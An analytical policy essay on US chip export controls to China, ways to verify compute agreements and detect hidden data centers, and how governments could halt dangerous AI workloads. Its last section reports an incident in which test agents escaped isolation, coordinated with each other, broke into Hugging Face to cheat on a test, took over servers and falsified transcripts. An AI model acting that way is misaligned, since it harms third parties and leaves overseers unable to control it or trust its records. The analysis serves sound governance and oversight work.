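Many restricted chips reach China despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip used as much power as an H100, that would be about 1.2 million chips, near the top of Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or canceled since the November rule, so that rule is already having some effect.

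Export controls can delay the growth of China's stock of AI chips by a useful amount of time, but a rough calculation puts the delay in months rather than years. If the stock grows at the world's rate of 3.3-fold a year, halving it causes a delay of about seven months. Stopping all past smuggling would have cut the stock by a third, a delay of about four months. Delivering all 879,000 approved chips would have moved it forward by almost as much, if they were as powerful as H200s. The capabilities of Chinese models would change less in each case, because better methods also contribute to progress.

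Chinese developers have been frank about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had received less training compute. Developers who want more chips have a motive to complain about the controls, but a company gains little by admitting that its product is worse.

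The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to interpret. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The comparison begins after the first controls, so it cannot show how large the gap would have been without them. In mid-2026 the gap appeared to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). By October the figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

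Two months later the gap between American and Chinese models had widened. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The best Chinese model scored 47, 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Some of the change comes from a new version of the test that gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks for AI agents. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, when the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

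A single release can therefore change the apparent gap greatly. Estimates in months also depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the nearest American model above it, the nearest one below it, or a smooth trend, and will get a different answer each time.

Huxiu attributes the recent widening of the gap between American and Chinese models partly to compute, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. It also points to American companies' growing use of AI in their own research, which fits Anthropic's argument that an advantage in compute compounds. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months and names export controls as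 one cause, along with still-maturing Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. The controls very probably hold Chinese developers back, but nobody has isolated their effect well enough to estimate it reliably.

### Fewer frontier developers

Controls could lower risk by keeping some companies away from the frontier. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely. An agreement to slow down is also easier to reach among three companies than among thirty. China has many potential competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese companies.

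Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now hold all ten top places in the Artificial Analysis ranking. The absence of Chinese companies is consistent with the controls working, but European companies are also absent, even though they can buy as many American chips as they can afford. Money and expertise evidently limit the number of frontier developers even without export controls.

The controls on China also do not restrict new developers elsewhere. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reports that after the United States abandoned the diffusion rule, it reached a preliminary agreement that could send the United Arab Emirates up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Of these, 400,000 would go to American companies there and 100,000 to the Emirati company G42. G42's share for one year would be about twice the number of chips DeepSeek is thought to have. The expected license terms include American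 inspection rights and a ban on Chinese technology and staff, so these chips would at least be easier to monitor than smuggled ones.

### Less misuse, for a few months

Export controls won't stop a terrorist or criminal group from getting the few chips it needs to run a finished model, but they can delay when a dangerous model becomes available to download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. If a chip shortage delayed their developers by another three months, defenders would have seven months instead of four to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool.

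A three-month delay could matter a great deal for computer security, because companies can use that time to repair software with a better model. It would matter less for biological weapons, where defenses take years to build. The delay ends early if an American or European company releases an equally capable open model.

### Something to trade

The United States can offer to relax the controls in return for something it wants, as it did in 2025. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its license requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets. In November, after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put off a rule aimed at companies owned by firms already under restrictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier administrations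 had refused to bargain over such controls, and that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or revenue.

Beijing values relief from the chip export controls, but Washington has so far used them to obtain magnets and tariff revenue, with no concession on AI safety. Their bargaining value therefore counts in their favor only if some government intends to bargain over safety.

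### A harder race and less trust

Controls might make each country more determined to beat the other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's caution depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If controls lengthen the American lead by half and also increase enmity by half, the leader is no more cautious than before. Nobody can measure enmity on that scale, but the formula shows why a longer lead doesn't help if controls increase enmity too much.

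Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests that the drawback is real. The commerce ministry said the essay showed that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan also reports the views of three Chinese researchers whom the state-run Global Times had gathered. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation in slowing AI while trying to widen the American lead by withholding chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

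A state newspaper chose these critics, so their views are poor evidence of what Chinese experts generally think. But Xiang's objection does not depend on who published it. A Chinese official who reads that America will first extend its lead and then propose a joint slowdown could reasonably conclude that the slowdown is meant to make the lead permanent.

The two governments' actions are more encouraging than their statements. Ten days after the ministry's statement, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. The remote-access rule appeared in mid-November, just as Trump was about to travel to China, and he still went. Controls have evidently not prevented the two countries from talking. It is impossible to tell whether they have prevented a more ambitious agreement, because neither government has proposed one.

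China has also begun to copy export controls, proposing them on October 16 for 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one aim. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

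The draft seems partly retaliatory, and it could divide the world's AI industry further. It would also give Beijing a legal way to stop a Chinese company from sending a dangerous model abroad, which it may one day want to do for its own reasons. If the two governments ever agreed to keep certain models from spreading, each would already have an office and procedures for enforcing the agreement.

### China's own chip industry

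The most common argument against the controls is that they push China to make the chips it can no longer buy. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds that restrictions have sped up Chinese investment and workarounds, and may have reduced the revenue that American firms spend on research. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that Chinese firms would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

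Half of the market amounts to few chips, because the market is small when imports are restricted. Huawei's output is only a few percent of Nvidia's, and Anthropic's figures show that share shrinking in 2027. Huawei also had some of its Ascend chips made at TSMC in Taiwan, using other design firms as intermediaries, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some experts consider high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle to making more chips, and China has reportedly pressed the United States to relax the controls on it. The quality of Chinese chips is less well documented. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could order the bureau to report on whether Chinese firms can make chips of consistent quality in the numbers they need.

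Selling more chips would probably not have kept China dependent, either. In 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, Beijing adopted a policy that aimed for a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The H200 offers partial evidence that Beijing wants its own industry whatever Washington does. When Washington moved to allow H200 sales to China in December 2025, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s in August under case-by-case permits, but required them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

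By 2025, however, China had seen the United States cut off one chip after another and had good reason to doubt that the H200 would stay available. Looser controls in 2022 might have made Chinese companies more willing to rely on Nvidia and left Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. Controls on chipmaking equipment are easier to defend on this point than controls on finished chips, because they directly limit what China can make.

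A strong Chinese chip industry would increase risk mostly by making agreements harder to verify, because a chip registry that began at TSMC's factories would no longer be enough. If China made several million H100-equivalents a year, any treaty would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

### Efficient and open models

Developers who lack chips have more reason to find methods that need fewer of them. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner path than American ones, and DeepSeek built a competitive model on chips whose connections had been deliberately slowed. If such methods spread, they lower the compute needed for dangerous capabilities everywhere, which weakens every strategy that depends on controlling chips.

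The latest evidence does not suggest that the chip shortage has made Chinese developers more efficient overall. On the Artificial Analysis tests that Huxiu cites, the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency because they also reflect better hardware and company strategy. But American developers also save a lot of money by improving their methods, and they have many more chips for the experiments this takes. A shortage probably changes which methods Chinese researchers look for more than it speeds up their overall progress.

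The link between chip shortages and open release is also plausible but weak. A company without enough chips to serve customers abroad can publish its model and let them run it on their own chips. But companies also publish models to attract developers, recruit researchers and undercut competitors, and Meta released its Llama models with no shortage of chips. Evidence that Chinese companies stopped publishing their models when they obtained more compute would make the argument much stronger.

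This channel is important because publication cannot be undone. Even one open release of a very dangerous model that would have stayed closed without the controls could outweigh the benefit of years of delay.

### The stakes over Taiwan

Export controls could make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely by giving China less to lose from a war. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips used in AI to Chinese customers, according to a Reuters report that the Congressional Research Service cites. The threat of losing Taiwanese chips is a weaker deterrent if China already can't buy them. The controls also increase American losses from a war relative to China's, because TSMC makes almost every leading chip that American companies use. A Chinese government that expected to lose the AI race decisively might see a blockade as a way to stop the race.

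This effect is probably small. China still depends on Taiwan for many less advanced chips, it would face sanctions and perhaps American forces if it attacked, and its claim to the island is much older than AI. No study has measured how the controls have changed the likelihood of a war. But a war would do so much harm that even a small change in its likelihood matters. If the controls added one percentage point to the chance of a war between nuclear powers, they would need large benefits elsewhere to be worthwhile. Such a war would also probably end any hope of the two sides inspecting each other's data centers.

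### Chips out of sight

When buyers cannot get chips legally, some get them illegally, without any official record of where the chips go. Washington learned from a licensed H200 sale how many chips went to China, who received them and who would use them remotely. The January rule also required the recipient to screen its own customers. These records are far from perfect because American officials have trouble inspecting buyers in China, but they are better than nothing. If most of China's foreign chips had arrived under license, a future agreement to count chips would begin with fewer gaps in the records.

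Closing the rental market has a similar drawback. Chinese companies that trained models in Malaysian or Singaporean data centers were using chips that the United States could in principle locate and cut off. That control was imperfect in practice, since the Singapore firm Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies such access (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, NPR). SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the new rule by training at home and running finished models overseas. Training would then move to China, where outsiders can see least, though there would probably be less of it because China does not have enough chips at home to replace everything its companies rented.

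The reduction in total compute from export controls matters more than the loss of visibility for a strategy that aims to hold a lead, but the opposite may be true for one that depends on inspections.

### What decides the net effect

The effect of export controls on catastrophic risk depends on how they change American AI development as well as Chinese capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and Chinese AI adds another 5 percentage points. Controls that halve the Chinese part remove 2.5 points. If they also make the race more hostile, so that American companies take more risks and the American part rises to 22.5%, total risk is unchanged. If instead the US government uses the longer lead to slow American companies, and the American part falls to 15%, total risk falls by 7.5 points, 5 of which come from the slowdown.

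The example puts most of the risk on the American side because American companies are ahead and would probably reach dangerous capabilities first. Someone who thinks Chinese developers are much more reckless, or that a permanent Chinese victory would itself be a catastrophe, would assign a larger risk to the Chinese side and find the controls worthwhile even if the United States never slowed down. Someone who thinks almost all the danger comes from the most advanced system would conclude that holding back the second-placed country achieves little by itself.

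The controls are most likely to lower risk if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, before China can make enough chips, and if the United States uses the time. They are most likely to raise it if the critical period comes later, if they prevent an otherwise achievable agreement, or if they provoke a conflict over Taiwan. On present evidence, the controls appear to delay Chinese developers and the open models they publish by a few months, a modest but fairly well supported benefit. The main harms are less certain but could be much larger, so a confident verdict either way is hard to justify. Controls on chipmaking equipment are easier to defend than frequent changes to the rules on finished chips. Those changes give China a reason to distrust its suppliers and still let hundreds of thousands of chips through.

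The next year should provide better evidence. If the remote-access rule works, Chinese models should fall further behind after the February 2027 deadline, and by more than the crackdown on distillation can explain. If Huawei's output began to grow faster than Nvidia's, the delay would be temporary, but the loss of a single point of control over chip production would be permanent. American behavior matters just as much. After four years of controls, the latest ranking gives the United States its clearest advantage so far. If Washington responds with a waiting period or limits on AI research, the case for the controls becomes much stronger. A Chinese offer to accept inspections in exchange for chips would be a different test, because Washington would have to choose between keeping its lead and reaching an agreement.

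## Whether hidden chips and forbidden training can be detected

A government that can hide a large training run can cheat on a treaty halt or on a paced agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of catching it into three questions:

- Do the models and workloads that a country declares follow the rules?
- Do those declarations account for everything its known data centers did?
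- Does the country have data centers, or large collections of chips, that it has not declared?

Suppose a country declares a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a realistic 4×10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the site can perform about 3.5×10²⁵ operations in 100 days. If the operator declares training runs totalling 2×10²⁵, inspectors can check that those runs used permitted methods, but they also have to account for the other 1.5×10²⁵. The chips may have been idle 43% of the time, or the operator may have completed a secret run 15 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Accounting for all of this site's computing would not help inspectors find sites the country did not declare.

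Existing laws make very little attempt to detect hidden chips or forbidden training. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), American, European and Chinese rules have relied on self-reporting by developers, which cannot replace outside oversight. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and Britain have not set up any independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

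### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, consider rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | A rival may not trust the manufacturer |
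| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did, and a trusted cluster re-runs parts of it | Someone has to make the sensors and build the trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
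| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

These layers fail for different reasons, which is why Baker and colleagues want several of them. If a manufacturer secretly builds a way around a chip's security features, a tap on the cable outside can still record the traffic. If the operator disguises the traffic, a power meter may show that the chips did more work than declared. These devices work even if no employee talks, and if the operator fools every device, an engineer who knows about it may still talk.

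If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. A hidden data center is harder to catch, because nobody can attach a tap or a meter to a building they have not found, and a chip's security features help little if inspectors never see its logs. That leaves the three layers that depend on people, which would all miss the site one time in eight under the same assumptions. Strict secrecy weakens all three at once, so the real chance of missing it is probably higher.

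The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build many of these solutions or test them against attacks. Baker and colleagues expect that, until that happens, a determined operator could probably get around the devices and chip features.

### Watching the data centers that inspectors know about

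Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection is ready now. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras to confirm that none leave, and check that the power is off at a site that should be closed. But inspection takes a lot of labor, and inspectors can't tell from a visit what the chips did the week before.

Power readings are also available now. They show that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would cause false alarms. Software that combines power readings with data on network and chip use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. If it wrongly flagged 5% of permitted work, inspectors would have to investigate 50 false alarms for every 1,000 permitted jobs. The tests behind the 95% figure involved cooperative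 operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who wants to mislead it.

Limiting communication between chips looks more promising, because training moves far more data than inference. While a model trains, chips repeatedly combine their changes to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, one full update is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. The text that users send and receive fits easily within such a limit. In experiments for MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, bandwidth limits separated training from inference. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype limiter. Inspectors would see only how much data moved, so companies would reveal few secrets.

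The method could still fail if developers learn to train with much less communication. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and there is little public evidence on how well such training works across thousands of racks of chips.

Network taps would let inspectors check the computing work a cluster does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every wire that carries data between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would compute a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint, and a facility designed to protect secrets would analyze it.

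The facility could re-run a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If auditors check a random fraction *f* of all jobs, the chance that they miss all *n* forbidden jobs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a 1% sample, they would miss all the forbidden jobs 37% of the time if there were 100, but less than 1% of the time if there were 500. Frontier training involves so much computation that a small sample could be enough, provided the taps record everything.

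Two companies have built prototype network taps. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that operators could add to existing data centers, and invites corrections from engineers and policy experts. It is unclear whether the taps can handle the traffic inside a cluster, or whether manufacturers could make enough of them in time. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* suggests starting with a demonstration at a site that only runs finished models.

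Plan A would combine communication limits, taps and re-running with periodic wiping of the chips' memory. Several problems remain open:

- **Telling training from inference.** Re-running a program confirms its output, but somebody must still decide whether the program trains a model. A list of approved models and code would make this easier.
- **Protecting secrets.** If the rival controls the computer that re-runs the work, it could leak algorithms or users' messages. If the operator controls it, the rival cannot be sure which program it ran.
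- **Wiping memory quickly.** In an early test, Amodo needed about a day to wipe one rack, and more than 100 terabytes of storage remained unwiped. A data center could not stop for a day at a time without losing much of its output.

A *zero-knowledge proof* could help protect secrets, because it lets an operator prove a fact about a computation without revealing the data. Such proofs are currently far too slow to cover all the work in a data center, but proving only a sample might be practical. Even if a proof took a million times as much computing as the original work, proving one output in a billion would use only 0.1% of the site's compute.

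A chip that securely counts its own operations is the strongest option but among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, then 4 more years to get them into enough chips. Work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that control over the chip supply could weaken so much between 2032 and 2036 that governments could no longer require the features, which leaves little time to spare.

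These chips would not have to be impossible to break, because a government laboratory could open and alter a few of them, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends designs that show signs of tampering, so that inspectors can discover an attack by examining a sample. A flaw inserted at the factory is more worrying because it could affect every chip in a production run.

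### How small a data center can inspectors find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden chips will become impossible sooner than the other parts of verification. Those other parts are preventing forbidden uses of monitored chips and bringing newly made chips under monitoring. Neither becomes much harder when the violation is small, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site however few chips it has, and governments can track or halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips.

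Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on chips already under monitoring than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Two of the eight, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and the Compute Pause Button that Koopmanschap helped design, include no measures for finding hidden chips.

A hidden site becomes harder to recognize as it shrinks. The training figures below again assume 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip:

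| H100-equivalents at the site | What an observer could see | Largest training run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge facility that is difficult to conceal | 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers that look out of place on so small a building | 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP |

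Satellites work well for finding data centers with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts or more. In one test, an image classifier recognized every data center above that power and missed all four below it. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but they need permission to fly over and still photograph only the outside of a building. Electricity records are also most useful for finding large sites. At most about 1,300 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one, but a site with 100 chips uses no more power than millions of ordinary businesses. Sales records and informants have no sharp size cutoff, but they are less likely to expose smaller sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer documents.

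The 10,000 figure comes from one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Satellites are therefore useful for some agreements but nearly useless for others. The strictest of the eight proposals bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others set the limit at 10²⁷. A cheater training for a year would need about 80 H100-equivalents to exceed the lower limit and about 80,000 to exceed the higher one. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, in two years fewer than 9,000 would be enough to match a model trained at the higher limit today, and satellites might miss a site of that size.

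### Testing the 98.5% estimate

Plan A would track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), but public data cover a smaller share. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could identify most of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Reaching 98.5% would mean reducing that number to about 300,000.

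Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can order companies to hand over records. But a sales record shows who bought a chip, not where it is now. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that middlemen diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, enough for about 450 chips at $30,000 each. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reports of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of its median estimate of the true number.

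Location checks could improve the records. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Some existing chips could probably support these checks after a software update. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would learn that it was missing, but they would still have to find it.

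The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* also estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, that the United States carries out its side competently, and that China leaves no unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about this estimate and remain quite uncertain.

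Smuggling provides a rough test of the AI Futures Project's range for how much compute China could hide. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was between 3% and 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, well above the share the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide. But Plan A assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents by early 2029, and the same smuggled chips would be 0.3% of that. The AI Futures Project's range is therefore plausible if smuggling grows much more slowly than legal sales. It looks optimistic if smuggling keeps pace, or if Beijing expects a deal several years ahead and starts hiding chips earlier.

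The number of hidden chips matters more than the percentage. A secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 19 days and reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty in less than half an hour. Tracking 98.5% of chips would therefore not be nearly enough to enforce a halt, but it might be enough for Plan A, which only needs to keep any secret project well behind the monitored ones.

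Detection also has to be fast. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that finding a violation after several days could be too late, because AI might already have vastly improved itself or the cheater might have copied the model elsewhere. The concern is mainly that a government would misuse the vast number of chips in its monitored sites. A small secret project would move more slowly, giving spies more time to find it. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic of Plan A guesses that espionage would have more than a 70% chance of exposing a project with 100,000 hidden chips, at least if countries had already dismantled their chip industries. That chance might deter a cautious government, but it leaves a large risk if one undetected project could cause a catastrophe.

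### Verifying limits on research

Limits on research would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to judge an experiment's purpose as well as its size. Researchers often need only a few chips to develop a new method, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective for detecting secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Short-notice inspections have a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand one at any facility in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member ever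 has.

Known AI companies would be easier to watch. An AI system could scan their code for forbidden experiments and report only what inspectors need, though somebody would have to ensure that it was reliable and had access to all the code. Inspectors could also review every large training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but this review could keep the team from using it in a large declared data center.

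Detection becomes harder as AI systems do more of the research. Today a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips, and those people can be followed, interviewed or persuaded to talk. Scher points out that once AI can do the work, the project will need only chips. Whistleblower programs and interviews would then be much less useful, and inspectors would depend more on finding the hardware. However, monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer objections than monitoring people closely. Inspectors could scan what models on monitored chips are asked to do, but they would not see a model running in secret.

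Scher also lists lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring of employees' computers. He warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A research ban therefore requires more intrusion into people's lives than a limit on data centers, and provides less certainty.

### Which agreements could governments verify?

Governments could use existing tools to verify an agreement about large physical sites. They could exchange lists of data centers above 10 megawatts, limit the number or size of new ones, or close particular sites while inspectors watched. They could also confirm that countries were not building advanced chip factories. A government might still hide a moderately large site, so these agreements are most useful when cheating requires close to 100,000 chips.

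With more investment, inspectors could probably confirm that known data centers were running finished models and not training new ones. Communication limits and taps are the best candidates for this because operators could add them to existing chips. Plan A allows one or two years, which seems reasonable for working prototypes but short for equipping every large data center. Methods for verifying rules that permit only certain kinds of training would take longer to develop, and the most secure chip features would probably take most of a decade.

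Plan A's ceiling on AI capabilities raises a different problem. Inspectors might be able to prove that a company tested the right model and reported its score honestly. But Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model was below the ceiling.

No known method can confirm that a country has no hidden cluster of a few hundred chips, or that none of its researchers are running forbidden experiments on eight chips. MIRI's proposed treaty would require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Countries would have to sign it knowing that some violations could escape detection, and rely on control of new chips to keep the hidden stock from growing while the old chips wore out.

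## Whether a government could stop dangerous AI workloads in an emergency

If AI agents are attacking hospitals or power grids, a government may have only hours to respond, whereas inspectors checking compliance with a treaty can take weeks to investigate a suspicious data center. Somebody has to notice the attack and find the computers running the agents. An official with the authority to stop them has to give the order, and the operator has to carry it out. Then somebody has to deal with any copies running elsewhere.

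Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the capacities that a halt would need and grade how ready each one is. A high grade means that no technological obstacle remains, a medium grade that real use would still take significant effort, and a low grade that engineers lack even a working prototype. Some of their grades, arranged by the steps of an emergency, are:

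| Step | More ready | Less ready |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reporting rules, whistleblowers (high) | AI systems that audit developers (low) |
| Locating | Shipment records, data center inspections (high) | Chips that report their location (low) |
| Deciding | Compute thresholds (high) | Capability thresholds (medium) |
| Halting | Controls at the data center (high) | Controls built into chips or software (low) |
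| Containing copies | Limits on open release (high) | Security for model files (medium); control of consumer hardware (low) |

A high grade means only that engineering does not prevent a government from having the capacity, not that any government has it. Two events in the summer of 2026 give a better idea of how a real emergency might go.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the agents ran on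 a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A technical report by OpenAI supplies most of the other dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over a server, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
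| July 11 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 12 | Many of the agents stopped at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to discover its link to the attack and stop the tests |
| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down one version that it had missed |

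Hugging Face removed the agents in about two days without knowing whose they were. OpenAI took nine days to find out they were its own. In the meantime, agents went on to break into OpenAI's internal systems. Hugging Face could close its own network but could not switch off the computers running the agents.

The biggest interruption to the attack may have been luck. The eleven agents that did most to coordinate the attack had all stopped by early on July 12. METR thinks an outside process probably ended many of the runs at once, but it does not know what the process was or why it ended them. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

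The response to the June 27 alert is more troubling than the slow response in July. The alert came two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to the right test and had the power to stop the test but chose not to, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

### Noticing an attack and tracing it

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of what models write as they reason. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In August the company was still building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

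OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications it saw were small experiments, but more capable agents might falsify records on a larger scale.

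A government would probably learn of such an accident only if the company or the victim reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only internally.

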